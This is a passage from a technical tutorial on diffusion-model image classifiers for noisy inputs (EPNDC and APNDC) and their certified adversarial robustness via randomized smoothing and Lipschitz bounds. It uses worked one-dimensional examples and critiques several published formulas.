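The distance between the means is easier to interpret in terms of scores. In this literature a score is the gradient of a log-density with respect to the image, the direction in which the image becomes more probable fastest. (The class scores discussed so far are unrelated.) Tweedie's formula, as Daras, Dimakis and Daskalakis (2024), in *Consistent Diffusion Meets Tweedie*, state it, gives the score of a noisy image from the ideal denoiser:

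∇ log p(x_t|y) = (h(x_t, σ_t, y) − x_t) / σ_t²

The noise added to x_τ has a score too. Given x_τ, the noisier image x_t is Gaussian around x_τ with variance σ_t² − σ_τ², so its score is (x_τ − x_t) / (σ_t² − σ_τ²). Subtracting the model's mean from the posterior's gives

(σ_t² − σ_{t−1}²) [ (x_τ − x_t)/(σ_t² − σ_τ²) − (h(x_t, σ_t, y) − x_t)/σ_t² ]

The first score in the brackets points from x_t back to x_τ. The second points towards images that are typical of class y under the model at that noise level. For closely spaced noise levels, each term of the bound is σ_t (σ_t − σ_{t−1}) times the squared length of the vector in the brackets. Kingma and Gao write the ordinary denoising loss in the same way, except that the first score points back to the clean image.

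The line example confirms that this is the right quantity. If both classes have spread s, the average squared difference between the scores at level σ_t is larger for the minus class by 4x_τ/(s² + σ_t²)². Weighting this by σ_t and integrating from σ_τ upwards gives 2x_τ/(s² + σ_τ²), which is the exact log odds for a noisy value. With s = σ_τ = 0.5, the log odds are 4x_τ, half of what they would be if the same value were clean.

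Multiplying the bracket by σ_t² − σ_τ² turns it into an error of prediction: x_τ minus a guess at x_τ made from x_t. The guess is

[(σ_t² − σ_τ²) h(x_t, σ_t, y) + σ_τ² x_t] / σ_t²

Suppose x_τ = 0.6 in the same example, and the extra noise that takes it from level 0.5 to level 1 moves it to 1.03. The plus denoiser returns 1.01 and the minus denoiser −0.59. The formula then gives 1.01 and −0.19 as guesses of x_τ, which are off by 0.41 and 0.79, so this draw favours the plus class. The classifier can therefore measure how well each class explains the noisy value without knowing the clean one.

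Daras and colleagues use this prediction error for a different purpose, training diffusion models when only noisy images are available. They prove that, at noise levels above that of the data, the denoiser that minimises the average error is the ideal denoiser for clean images. Their proof applies Tweedie's formula to x_t twice, first as a noisy version of x_0 and then as a noisy version of x_τ. This gives EPNDC some reassurance that a denoiser trained in the usual way on clean images is also the correct one for the new bound. But the theorem concerns the average error over many noisy images, whereas EPNDC compares errors on a single one.

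*Score Distillation Beyond Acceleration* (2025) trains with the same loss. It also assumes that the noise level in the data is known, and keeps σ_t at or above that level. A lower σ_t would require an image cleaner than the data, which adding noise cannot produce.

### Whose variance belongs in the weight

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two Gaussians divides the squared distance between their means by the variance of the second one. In the bound, the second distribution is the model's. Chen and colleagues define the model's variance as σ_{t−1}² (σ_t² − σ_{t−1}²)/σ_t², apart from the index shift noted earlier, but their weight contains the posterior's variance. The ratio of the posterior's variance to the model's is

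(1 − σ_τ²/σ_{t−1}²) / (1 − σ_τ²/σ_t²)

For clean images, σ_τ is zero and the two variances are equal. When σ_τ is positive, their ratio is below 1, and it approaches 1 as the gap between neighbouring noise levels becomes small compared with their distance from σ_τ. With σ_τ = 0.25 and steps of 0.01, the published weight for the step from 0.27 to 0.26 is 1.89 times the weight that the model's variance would give. For the step from 0.51 to 0.50, it is only 1.3% too large.

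Despite this discrepancy, the published formula with the right constant is still a lower bound, though a looser one. The posterior's variance is never the larger of the two, so the formula subtracts at least as much as it should. The looseness is proportional to each class's squared distance, so it varies between classes and could change a close decision.

The simpler fix is to use the model's variance in the weight, which in score form makes each term ½ (σ_t² − σ_{t−1}²)(σ_t²/σ_{t−1}²) times the squared difference. One could also make the published weight exact by giving the model the posterior's variance in every step above τ + 1, since the bound permits any reverse variance. But the model would then change whenever the defender chose a different σ_τ, and likelihoods at two noise levels would come from different models.

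### The noisiest terms and the choice of weight

A larger practical problem arises when σ_t is just above σ_τ. If the extra noise is √(σ_t² − σ_τ²) ε, the score aimed at x_τ is −ε/√(σ_t² − σ_τ²), and its length grows without limit as σ_t approaches σ_τ. For a CIFAR-10 image with σ_τ = 0.25, the typical length is 57 at σ_t = 1 and 776 at σ_t = 0.26. The difference between the model's scores for two classes does not grow in the same way. A denoiser cannot help much either, because it cannot separate the new noise from the noise already in the image.

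In the line example with equal spreads of 0.5, σ_τ = 0.25 and a noisy value of 0.5, a single draw favours the wrong class 6% of the time at σ_t = 1 and 45% of the time at σ_t = 0.26. If the value were clean, a draw at σ_t = 0.26 would favour the wrong class 30% of the time. Comparisons are nearly random when σ_t is close to σ_τ, as they are near zero noise in the clean-image bound, and the noisy-image bound gives them a large weight.

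Chen and colleagues tried five weights for EPNDC at σ_τ = 0.25, using EDM and the 512 CIFAR-10 test images from their comparison on clean inputs.

| Weight on the squared distance between means | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Derived from the bound | 67.5% |
| Derived, but zero unless σ_t > 1 | 82.8% |
| Linear | 43.8% |
| Linear, but zero unless σ_t > 0.5 | 77.0% |
| Normalized (one over the squared distance) | 81.6% |

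Discarding the lower noise levels corrected the classification of about 78 more images with the derived weight and about 170 more with the linear weight. Chen and colleagues infer that the upper part of the derived weight may be close to the best choice. They also call the derived weight the worst they tried, although the linear weight did far worse in this table.

Two of the printed formulas may not match what they ran. The formula for the linear weight divides by σ_t − σ_0, so it is not linear. The normalized weight, if computed separately for each class, would make every term equal to 1 and leave all classes tied. Presumably they instead took the distance from an average over classes or from a model without a class label.

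Dropping terms may help for either of the reasons suggested for clean images: chance in the noise draws or network errors at low noise. In the line example, noise levels between 0.25 and 1 account for three quarters of the log odds. But with one draw at each level from 0.3 to 2 in steps of 0.1, weighted by the bound's formula for closely spaced levels, the sum gives the wrong class about one time in ten. Leaving out the levels up to 1 almost eliminates these errors.

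The score with the truncated weight is also a lower bound on the average log-likelihood of x_τ after further noise has brought it to level 1. The truncated weight equals the derived weight multiplied by 0 up to noise level 1 and by 1 above it. Because this multiplier never decreases as the noise increases, Kingma and Gao's argument applies with x_τ in place of the clean image. The best result in the table therefore comes from a likelihood bound, but for an image with four times as much noise as the one that EPNDC received.

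For their main experiments, Chen and colleagues multiplied w_t^(τ) by the ratio of EDM's training weight to the clean-image bound's weight, so that at σ_τ = 0 the classifier uses the training weight, which had worked best on clean images. With smoothing, this version reached a certified accuracy of 77.4% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25. They do not claim that this choice is optimal, and dropping the lower noise levels also improved it. Another way of extending the training weight to noisy images gives the same result at σ_τ = 0 but differs everywhere else, and the derivation gives no reason to prefer either.

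They also tried to learn the weight from data. Training was difficult because the squared distances varied so much between draws, and using a smooth curve with fewer parameters still took too long. They concluded that deriving the best weight directly seems infeasible.

### Gaussian noise and adversarial perturbations

The noise in x_τ is Gaussian, independent of the image, and of a level that the defender knows exactly because the defender added it. An adversarial perturbation has none of these properties. Under attack, the base classifier receives

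x_0 + δ + σ_τ ε

where δ is the attacker's shift. EPNDC takes account of σ_τ in its posterior mean, in its weight and in the range of its sum. It has no term for δ.

The inequality still holds after the attack, since it holds at every point in pixel space, but it then bounds the likelihood of the shifted noisy image. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the attack moves the input from 0.3 to −0.1, and both classes have a spread of 0.5. With σ_τ = 0.5 and exact likelihoods, 73% of the noisy copies are classified as plus before the attack and 42% after it, so the majority changes even though every likelihood is correct. Any protection comes from the majority vote, because the share of copies assigned to each class changes only gradually as the input shifts.

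A defender also cannot represent the attack as a little extra noise by raising σ_τ in the formulas, because the attack is concentrated in one direction while the noise is spread over all 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. In its own direction, an ℓ2 attack of length 0.5 amounts to two standard deviations of noise of level 0.25, even though the noise has a typical total length of 13.9, about 28 times that of the attack.

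Adding more actual noise reduces the attack's relative size but also hides fine detail. The least noisy image that EPNDC can use is x_τ itself, whereas the Diffusion Classifier can also use lower noise levels, at which that detail remains visible. Chen and colleagues warn that in datasets of small images with many classes, even mild noise can make an image impossible to classify.

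## Averaging over denoised and re-noised images

Kingma and Gao's bound for noisy images requires the clean image, which a smoothed classifier does not have. The Approximated Posterior Noised Diffusion Classifier (APNDC) substitutes a diffusion model's estimate of the clean image. It removes the noise from x_τ, adds fresh noise, and scores each class by a bound averaged over the resulting copies. Chen and colleagues found that APNDC certified more images than EPNDC, although APNDC's score is no longer a bound on the log-likelihood of the image it receives.

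### The algorithm

Given a noisy image x_τ and its noise level σ_τ, APNDC works as follows.

1. Denoise x_τ once, without a class label, to get x̄_0 = h(x_τ, σ_τ).
2. At each noise level σ_t above σ_τ, add fresh noise to the result: x_t = x̄_0 + σ_t ε.
3. Denoise x_t once for every class, to get h(x_t, σ_t, y).
4. Take the squared distance between each class's reconstruction and x̄_0, multiply it by the loss weight, and add up the results over all levels.
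5. Choose the class with the smallest total.

The printed algorithm does not specify how to draw x_t. Step 2 follows the paper's derivation, but a remark elsewhere in the paper describes a different version, which comes up again below. (As with EPNDC, the printed algorithm also leaves out the minus sign in front of the sum.)

The running example, with classes centred at +1 and −1 and spreads of 0.5, shows one round of this. Let σ_τ = 1 and x_τ = 0.4. The best estimate of the clean value is 0.88 if it belongs to the plus class and −0.72 if it belongs to the minus class. The ideal denoiser without a label weights these estimates by the class probabilities. The plus class has a probability of 65%, so x̄_0 = 0.33. If σ_t = 2 and the draw is ε = 0.3, then x_t = 0.93. The plus denoiser returns 1.00 and the minus denoiser returns −0.89. They miss x̄_0 by 0.67 and 1.21, so this draw favours the plus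 class.

The first denoising has to be done without a label, because the classes can only be compared on the same image. If each class were scored on its own denoised estimate, the plus class would be scored on 0.88 and the minus class on −0.72, and both would fit well. The log odds in favour of plus would fall to 0.03, although the exact value is 0.64.

### The bound

Let x̂_τ = x̄_0 + σ_τ ε be a re-noised copy, an image with the same amount of noise as the input but a different draw of it. The derivation, in an appendix to the certification paper, starts from an identity for the average log-likelihood of such copies:

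E[log p(x̂_τ|y)] = E[log q(x̂_τ|x̄_0)] − KL( q(x̂_τ|x̄_0) ‖ p(x̂_τ|y) )

The first term on the right depends only on the amount of noise and the number of pixel values, so it is the same for every class. The second term measures how far the distribution of the copies is from the model's distribution of noisy images in class y. Like the likelihood of a clean image, it involves an intractable integral over paths.

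The next step replaces the single noisy image by the whole path from level σ_τ up to σ_T. Two distributions over paths are at least as far apart, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, as the distributions of the paths' starting points. The substitution can therefore only increase the amount subtracted, and the identity becomes a lower bound. The divergence between paths then splits into one term for each step:

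E[log p(x̂_τ|y)] ≥ C − Σ ½ (1/σ_{t−1}² − 1/σ_t²) E‖h(x_t, σ_t, y) − x̄_0‖²

with the sum running over t from τ + 1 to T and x_t drawn around x̄_0 as in step 2. C includes a term for the last noise level, KL( q(x_T|x̄_0) ‖ p(x_T) ), which does not depend on the class. (The published derivation adds this term where it should subtract it, which makes no difference to the classification.)

Each term has the same form as in the bound for clean images, but the sum starts at a higher noise level. In the earlier example with three noise levels, the sum corresponds to e₂ + e₃. Chen and colleagues describe the proof as the discrete case of Kingma and Gao's.

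This form avoids two of the difficulties with EPNDC. Given x̄_0, the posterior has the same variance as the model's reverse step, so the weight is the same whichever variance is used. The first weight is also finite, so the sum can include the step down to σ_τ, which EPNDC must leave out.

The training loss has this form too, so a designer can insert the training weight directly, whereas EPNDC needs a partly arbitrary conversion. The printed algorithm uses the bound's weight instead. With EDM's training weight, the score would again become a mixture of bounds for different noise levels, with the bounds for levels above 5.2 subtracted. At σ_τ = 0.25, only about a fifth of the mixture's positive weight would go to copies at that level, and the rest to noisier ones. At σ_τ = 1, nearly half would go to copies at that level.

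### From the average to the input's own likelihood

The inequality holds for any x̄_0, even a bad estimate of the clean image. Using this average to classify x_τ needs a separate justification, for which Chen and colleagues offer approximations, not a proof.

They begin with EPNDC's posterior, the distribution of x_{t−1} given x_t and x_τ. They add the condition that the clean image equals x̄_0, and then drop x_τ:

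q(x_{t−1}|x_t, x_τ) = q(x_{t−1}|x_t, x_τ, x_0 = x̄_0) ≈ q(x_{t−1}|x_t, x_0 = x̄_0)

The equality is exact however good or bad the denoiser is, because the forward process adds noise in independent portions. Once x_τ is known, the clean image gives no further information about the noisier ones, so the equality would hold with any other image in place of x̄_0. The only approximation is dropping x_τ, and it can be rough. In the running example with σ_{t−1} = 1.1, σ_t = 1.2 and x_t = 1, x_{t−1} has mean 0.69 and standard deviation 0.33 given x_τ = 0.4, but mean 0.89 and standard deviation 0.44 given only x̄_0. The two distributions differ most at noise levels just above σ_τ, where x_τ almost determines x_{t−1}.

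A more convincing justification of the method starts from the average itself. Many clean images could have led to x_τ, and p(x_0|x_τ) gives the probability of each. One could draw a clean image from this distribution, add noise of level σ_τ, and record the log-likelihood of the result under each class. The average over many draws measures how well each class explains noisy images that might have come from the same original. The appendix introduces APNDC in these terms.

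The calculation uses only x̄_0, which for an ideal denoiser is the mean of p(x_0|x_τ), rather than clean images drawn from that distribution. Drawing samples would require running the reverse process from x_τ to a clean image many times, with many network evaluations per run. The mean takes only one evaluation, but it can be unlike any of the images it averages. If half the candidates have a dark patch on the left and half on the right, the mean has a pale patch on both sides.

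Even with perfect draws, the average would not equal log p(x_τ|y), and it can be larger or smaller. In the running example, the log-likelihood of x_τ = 0.4 under the plus class is −1.17, while the average over re-noised copies is −1.61. For the more unusual value x_τ = 3, the log-likelihood is −2.63, but the denoiser pulls the estimate back to 1.39 and the average over copies is −1.49. APNDC's score is a lower bound on this average, so it can exceed the log-likelihood of the input, which is the quantity that Bayes' rule requires.

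As with the bound gap, only errors that differ between classes can change the classification.

### Two cases on the line

When the two classes have equal spreads, the approximations do not change the decision. With σ_τ = 1, the exact log odds of a noisy value are 1.6 x_τ, so x_τ = 0.4 gives 0.64 in favour of the plus class. Averaging over re-noised copies gives 1.6 x̄_0, or about 0.52. Drawing clean values from p(x_0|x_τ) gives the same 0.52, because the log odds are linear in the value and their average therefore depends only on the mean of the draws.

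The averaged score understates the evidence, but x̄_0 always has the same sign as x_τ. The classifier therefore assigns every noisy value the same class as a classifier with exact likelihoods would, so the majority vote in randomized smoothing is also the same.

Now suppose that both classes are centred at 0, with spreads of 0.5 and 2. Only the size of a value can distinguish them. At σ_τ = 1, the noise widens the narrow class to a variance of 1.25 and the wide class to 5, and the exact log odds in favour of the narrow class are

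½ ln(5/1.25) − ½ x_τ² (1/1.25 − 1/5) = 0.693 − 0.3 x_τ²

For x_τ = 1.6, this is −0.075, so the wide class is slightly more probable.

The denoiser for the narrow class returns 0.32 and the one for the wide class returns 1.28. Their weighted average is x̄_0 = 0.82. A re-noised copy has an average square of 0.82² + 1 = 1.67, compared with x_τ² = 2.56 for the input. Replacing x_τ² with 1.67 gives log odds of +0.19, so APNDC classifies the input as narrow.

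Most of this error comes from using one denoised value instead of draws from p(x_0|x_τ). The possible clean values vary, which raises their average square, but the mean discards that variation. With draws, the average square of a copy rises to 2.41 and the log odds are −0.03, which correctly favours the wide class. The approximation shrinks the value, which makes it look more typical of the class with small values.

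A classifier with exact likelihoods would switch to the wide class once the size of x_τ passed 1.52, whereas APNDC switches only at about 2.00. Roughly 11% of noisy values fall between the two thresholds, but most of these have similar likelihoods under both classes, so accuracy falls only from 66% to 65% if the classes are equally common.

Something similar could happen with photographs, because the mean of many plausible images is smoother than any one of them. APNDC might then favour classes with large plain areas, such as airplanes against the sky, over classes with a lot of texture. Chen and colleagues did not report errors by class, so this is a guess. The guarantee in randomized smoothing holds for any base classifier, so an inaccurate likelihood can lower certified accuracy but cannot make a certificate false.

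### The nearly free ensemble

Chen and colleagues describe APNDC as functionally equivalent to an ensemble of EPNDC classifiers, with almost no extra computation. An ensemble combines the answers of several classifiers, or of one classifier on several versions of the input. Building this ensemble directly would mean making many re-noised copies of x̄_0, running EPNDC on each, and averaging the scores. A hundred copies would take a hundred times as long as one.

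APNDC avoids that cost because the average has a closed form. Adding noise of level σ_t to x̄_0 is the same as first making a copy at level σ_τ and then adding the rest of the noise. For a given x_t, many different copies could lie in between. EPNDC compares the model's score at x_t with one that points back to the particular copy. When these scores are averaged over all the copies that could have led to x_t, the result points back to x̄_0:

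E[ (x̂_τ − x_t)/(σ_t² − σ_τ²) | x_t, x̄_0 ] = (x̄_0 − x_t)/σ_t²

APNDC uses this score. The rest of the squared difference does not depend on the class. Each draw in APNDC therefore amounts to an average over infinitely many copies, and the only extra work is the network evaluation that produces x̄_0. With ten classes and a hundred noise levels, APNDC needs 1,001 evaluations instead of 1,000.

If EPNDC's bound includes every term and uses the model's own variances, its average over copies of x̄_0 exactly equals APNDC's bound. The classifiers that Chen and colleagues ran match less closely, because EPNDC drops one class-dependent term and uses a different weight.

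The closed form also makes the score much less dependent on chance, because APNDC adds noise of the full level σ_t, not just the small amount that separates σ_t from σ_τ. In the running example with σ_τ = 0.25 and x_τ = 0.5, a single draw at σ_t = 0.26 favours the wrong class 27% of the time with APNDC and 45% with EPNDC. At σ_t = 1, the figures are 1% and 6%. With one draw at each level from 0.3 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and the bound's weights, APNDC gives the wrong class about one time in 600, and EPNDC one time in ten.

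Chen and colleagues attribute EPNDC's weaker results to its poor weight and its lack of an ensemble. The line example suggests that these reasons overlap, because averaging over copies removes much of the randomness that EPNDC's weight magnifies. They do not report an experiment that runs EPNDC on explicit re-noised copies with the same weights, which would show how much of APNDC's advantage comes from the averaging.

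The copies differ only in their noise and are all centred on x̄_0, so averaging over them may provide less protection than the word "ensemble" suggests. If an attacker's change survives the first denoising, or if the denoiser makes a blurry cat look more like a dog, every copy contains the same mistake. Smoothing separately averages votes over thousands of noisy versions of the original input, and APNDC denoises each version afresh and makes a new set of copies from it.

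APNDC also averages log-likelihoods, whereas many ensembles average probabilities, and the two methods can choose different classes. This happens with the earlier narrow and wide classes if four copies lie at 0, 0, 0 and 3.3. Each of the first three gives the narrow class a probability of 67%, and the fourth gives it 7%. The average is 52%, so an ensemble that averages probabilities chooses the narrow class, as would a majority vote. The log odds of the narrow class are 0.69 for each of the first three copies and −2.57 for the fourth. Their average is −0.12, so APNDC chooses the wide class, because the one copy that fits the narrow class very badly outweighs the three that fit it fairly well.

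### Where the fresh noise goes

The derivation adds noise to the denoised image. The appendix describes the copies as images that are first denoised and then have noise added back, and a summary table in the paper gives the same formula. But when Chen and colleagues contrast APNDC with a simpler method, they write that they obtain the noisy samples by adding noise to x_τ. In that version,

x_t = x_τ + √(σ_t² − σ_τ²) ε

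and the classifier still compares the reconstruction with x̄_0. The total noise level is right in both versions, but in the second one the original noise stays in every sample.

The choice affects what the score means. If the classifier adds the noise to x_τ, it makes no re-noised copies, so the bound on their average log-likelihood no longer applies. The claim of an ensemble without extra computation fails too. The second version is closer to the paper's first approximation, which changes EPNDC's posterior but doesn't specify how to draw x_t.

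One advantage of the method is that, with two classes and ideal denoisers, it favors the more probable class at noise levels just above σ_τ. At these levels, x_t is almost the same as x_τ, so the classifier favors the class whose estimate of the clean image is nearest to the estimate made without a label. The estimate without a label is the average of the two class estimates, weighted by their probabilities, so it is always nearer to that of the more probable class.

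On the line, the versions differ little. With the bound's weight, ideal denoisers and all noise levels above σ_τ = 1, adding the noise to x_τ gives log odds of 0.51 in the first case, and the version in the derivation gives 0.52. In the second case the values are +0.05 and +0.19, which both favour the wrong class. The choice may matter to a different degree for photographs, where the network has 3,072 values to reconstruct and is not ideal.

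It is unclear from the paper which version produced the published results. Chen and colleagues name a public code repository, and the sampling line in the code would show which one they used. When reimplementing the method from the paper, it is worth testing both versions.

### Denoising first and then classifying

A simpler method is to clean the noisy image and then classify it with the ordinary Diffusion Classifier. Chen and colleagues tested this as a baseline and called it DiffPure+DC, after DiffPure, an earlier method that uses a diffusion model to clean images before classification.

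Both methods start with a denoised image, add noise to it, and compare each class's reconstruction with that image. If APNDC adds its noise to x̄_0, as in the derivation, the two calculations have the same form, except that the Diffusion Classifier also uses noise levels below σ_τ.

Those extra levels change what the classifier estimates. The full sum bounds log p(x̄_0|y), the log-likelihood of the denoised image as a clean member of the class. But x̄_0 is a blend of possible clean images and may not look like a member of any class. At low noise levels, the classifier's score depends on fine detail in x̄_0 that the denoiser has blurred or filled in. APNDC leaves out these levels, so it scores x̄_0 only after noise of at least σ_τ has hidden that detail.

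A third example shows how this can matter. Let the plus class have a spread of 0.25 around +1 and the minus class a spread of 0.5 around −1, with σ_τ = 0.5 and x_τ = 0.1. The plus class is slightly more probable. The estimate of the clean value is 0.82 for the plus class and −0.45 for the minus class, and their blend is 0.23. A clean value of 0.23 would be very unusual for the plus class, at three standard deviations from its mean, and somewhat less unusual for the minus class, so the Diffusion Classifier chooses minus. Noise of level 0.5 makes the difference in spread less important, so APNDC correctly chooses plus.

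The table gives the log odds for all three examples, assuming ideal denoisers, the bound's weight, and enough draws to remove random variation. Positive values favour the plus class in the first and third rows and the narrow class in the second.

| Example | Exact | APNDC | Denoise, then Diffusion Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spreads, x_τ = 0.4 | +0.64 | +0.52 | +2.62 |
| Same centre, spreads 0.5 and 2, x_τ = 1.6 | −0.075 | +0.19 | +0.13 |
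| Spreads 0.25 and 0.5, x_τ = 0.1 | +0.15 | +0.66 | −0.99 |

In the first row, the simpler method is far too confident because it treats an uncertain estimate as a clean value. In the second row, both methods are wrong, but the simpler one is slightly closer. So leaving out the low levels does not guarantee a better answer, even with ideal denoisers.

The results were clearer on CIFAR-10, where APNDC certified about 12 percentage points more images than the baseline at a radius of 0.25. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that their theory is useful in practice. The theory explains why the sum should start at σ_τ, but dropping the low noise levels might also help by reducing chance and network errors, even if the theory were wrong. Applying the Diffusion Classifier to x̄_0 with several starting levels would show whether σ_τ works better than similar cut-offs.

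*DiffSmooth* (2023) also adds a smoothing step after denoising an image with a diffusion model. This step, called local smoothing, is meant to bring the denoised versions into a common region. Chen and colleagues list *DiffSmooth* among the methods that pass denoised images to an ordinary discriminative classifier. Its smoothing therefore makes the input to a separate network more stable, while APNDC uses re-noised copies in the likelihood estimate itself.

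When the input has no added noise, there is no reason to discard the low noise levels. For practical use, Chen and colleagues recommend the ordinary Diffusion Classifier over both EPNDC and APNDC, and they expect it to be more robust than either. They base this expectation on intuition, and the guarantee they could prove for it directly is much weaker than the one that smoothing gives APNDC.

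## Guaranteed robustness from noisy-image classifiers

Chen and colleagues derived robustness guarantees in two ways. The first applies to the ordinary Diffusion Classifier and bounds how fast its class scores can change as the image changes. The second uses randomized smoothing with EPNDC or APNDC as the base classifier. On CIFAR-10, the best average certified radius from the first method is 0.156, while the second certifies more than half of the test images at a radius of 0.75.

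### How fast the scores can change

A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance d changes its output by at most Ld. Suppose the leading class is ahead by a margin m and every class score has Lipschitz constant L. An attacker who moves the image by d can lower the leader's score and raise a rival's by at most Ld each. The attacker must therefore move the image by at least m/(2L) to close the gap, so m/(2L) is a certified radius.

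The constants that one can prove for an ordinary deep network are usually too large to be useful. The Diffusion Classifier is easier to handle because its network only receives images with noise added, and the score averages over that noise. Leaving out the class label, one term of the score is

E‖h(x + σε) − x‖² = ∫ N(u; x, σ²I) ‖h(u) − x‖² du

where u is the noisy image. On the right-hand side, x appears in the Gaussian density and in the squared distance, but not inside the network. Differentiating with respect to x therefore doesn't involve the network's own gradient, which could be very large:

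∇ₓ E‖h − x‖² = E[(ε/σ) ‖h − x‖²] − 2 E[h − x]

To limit the length of this gradient, Chen and colleagues assume that the pixel values and the denoiser's outputs all lie between 0 and 1. Clipping the outputs guarantees that they stay in this range. (They also assume that the network is differentiable, which clipping would violate, but the argument holds without this.) The squared error then lies between 0 and D, the number of values in the image.

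The first term is longest if the error jumps from 0 to D as the noise crosses a plane through the image. Its length is then D/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.40 D/σ. The certification paper uses a limit twice as large, 0.80 D/σ, taken from *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Li, Razenshteyn and colleagues, 2019). The paper's own appendix derives the smaller constant for ordinary smoothing. The second term is never longer than 2√D.

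The printed lemma has a different second term, +(2/σ) E[h − x], with an extra factor of 1/σ and the opposite sign. The line example shows that the formula above is right. For a clean value of 0.5 in the plus class, with a spread of 0.5 and a noise level of 0.5, the average squared error falls at a rate of 0.25 as x moves towards the class mean. The formula above gives this rate, 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, while the printed one gives 0.25 + 1 = 1.25.

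The printed term would be correct if the classifier measured the error in the predicted noise. With x_t fixed, the true noise is (x_t − x)/σ, and differentiating the squared noise error gives the printed factor and sign. Chen and colleagues adapted the lemma from their single-model paper, so the term may be left over from a version written for noise prediction.

After division by D and the number of steps T, the published limit on the slope of a class score is

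L = (1/T) Σ (w_t/σ_t) (√(2/π) + 2/√D)

and the corrected one is

L = (1/T) Σ w_t (1/(σ_t√(2π)) + 2/√D)

The two errors partly offset each other. For CIFAR-10 images, the published term is larger than necessary, and therefore safe, at noise levels up to about 12, but too small above that. With the bound's own weight, which is almost entirely on low noise levels, the published certificates are valid and could be about twice as large.

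### From scores to probabilities

The theorem is about class probabilities, so the proof needs one more step. If the scores are f_i and Bayes' rule turns them into probabilities p_i, then

∇p_y = p_y [ (1 − p_y) ∇f_y − Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇f_i ]

Each gradient on the right has length at most L, and the other classes' probabilities add up to 1 − p_y. The right-hand side therefore has length at most 2p_y(1 − p_y)L, which is never more than L/2. Two tied classes whose scores change at rate L in opposite directions reach this limit.

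The certification paper instead gives L/(2√2), about 0.35L, which is too small by a factor of √2. It uses the Euclidean length of the vector of derivatives of p_y with respect to the scores, but if we know only that each score has slope at most L, we need the sum of the derivatives' absolute values. Correcting the constant reduces the certified radius from √2(p_A − p_B)/L to (p_A − p_B)/L, where p_A is a lower bound on the leading class's probability and p_B is an upper bound on the probability of any other class.

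Chen and colleagues set p_A = 1 and p_B = 0 to find the largest radius their theorem could certify, which is about 0.39. Correcting only the last step lowers it to 0.28, and using the smaller constant in the first gradient term would then roughly double it.

This ceiling matters less than it seems to, because it depends on the units of the score. Halving every loss weight halves L and doubles the ceiling, but it also brings the class probabilities closer together, so the radii for real images grow little. Measuring the margin in scores instead of probabilities removes this dependence, because a change of scale cancels exactly. It also gives larger radii when the probabilities are almost equal, as they are after division by about three million. With ten nearly tied classes, the corrected probability formula gives only a fifth of the score-based radius. The experiments used the scores, so the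 error of √2 does not affect their results.

### Average radii under three loss weights

The average certified radius was 0.0002 with the weights from the likelihood bound. Setting all weights to 1 raised it to 0.009, and setting them to zero at noise levels up to 0.5 raised it to 0.156.

The first figure, a radius of 0.0002, has almost no practical value. Digital images usually store brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so this radius is a twentieth of the smallest possible change to a stored picture. A radius of 0.009 allows five of an image's 3,072 values to change by one step each. Even a radius of 0.156 is less than a third of the usual ℓ2 attack limit of 0.5.

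The weights make such a difference because each noise level adds w_t/σ_t to the slope limit. Faint noise adds a lot to this limit but very little to the margin, so moving weight to heavier noise improves the ratio of margin to slope limit. But Chen and colleagues warn that this may reduce true robustness, because heavier noise makes the images harder to recognise. The average of 0.156 also depends on the published slope limit, so the correct value is smaller if much of the weight lies above noise level 12.

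The proof allows for a far worse denoiser than any real one, because it assumes that the score changes at the maximum rate all the way from the original image to the altered one. A ceiling of 0.39 corresponds to a limit of 1.28 on the slope of a class probability. The steepest slope Chen and colleagues found in a search on the CIFAR-10 test set was below 0.02. A search can miss steeper places, so the true maximum may be higher, and a small slope doesn't indicate robustness if the margin is equally small. But the difference between the limit and the measured slope suggests that the guarantee could be much stronger. They leave deriving a tighter one for the ordinary Diffusion Classifier to future work.

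### A guarantee from a majority vote

In randomized smoothing, let p_A be a lower limit on the share of noisy copies x_0 + σε to which the base classifier gives the leading label, and p_B an upper limit on the share for any other label. No perturbation shorter than

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can then change the winner. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations: Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

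Suppose σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. This is because shifting the image by a distance d shifts its noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. The leading class loses votes fastest if the base classifier's boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the shift. The leading class's share then falls from Φ(1.28) to Φ(1.28 − d/σ), where Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution below x. At d = 0.64 the share is one half and the vote is tied. With any other boundary, the leading class keeps at least as many votes.

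The line example reaches this worst case exactly. With σ = 0.5, plus received 73% of the votes at a clean value of 0.3. Φ⁻¹(0.73) is 0.6, so R = 0.3, which is the distance to the boundary at zero. The earlier attack moved the value by 0.4, which is more than R, and changed the majority.

A bound on the steepest slope of the vote share, like the one used for the Diffusion Classifier, would guarantee a radius of only σ√(π/2)(p_A − p_B). This is 0.50 in the case worked above and can never exceed 1.25σ. Salman and colleagues' stronger version accounts for the fact that a nearly unanimous vote share falls slowly at first. Its radius has no upper limit if one knows the vote shares exactly.

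Chen and colleagues point out that the smoothed certificate could be even tighter if the base classifier's output changed gradually, because the worst case requires a sudden jump. They found no closed formula for this improvement, which would also require averaging class probabilities instead of counting votes, because a vote switches abruptly from one label to another even when the underlying scores change smoothly.

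### What the guarantee requires of the likelihood

The proof does not depend on how the base classifier works. For example, if a classifier labels every picture "ship", its votes are unanimous, so on CIFAR-10 it would have a certified accuracy of about 10% at any radius that the number of votes allows. For the same reason, APNDC's certificates remain valid even with loss weights that do not give a bound on the likelihood.

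The quality of the likelihood estimate affects only how often the votes are right. With exact likelihoods, the base classifier would be as accurate on noisy images as any classifier could be. High certified accuracy is only weak evidence of good likelihoods, because any other method that labels noisy images correctly would also achieve it.

EPNDC and APNDC draw extra noise while computing their scores, so the same noisy copy can get different labels on different runs. The theorem still holds because it also covers base classifiers that assign each label a probability. The defender only has to draw the noise independently for each vote, after the attacker has chosen the image.

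The certificate also depends only on the perturbation's ℓ2 norm. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers every ℓ∞ change up to 2.3/255, well short of the usual attack limit of 8/255.

### How the number of votes caps the radius

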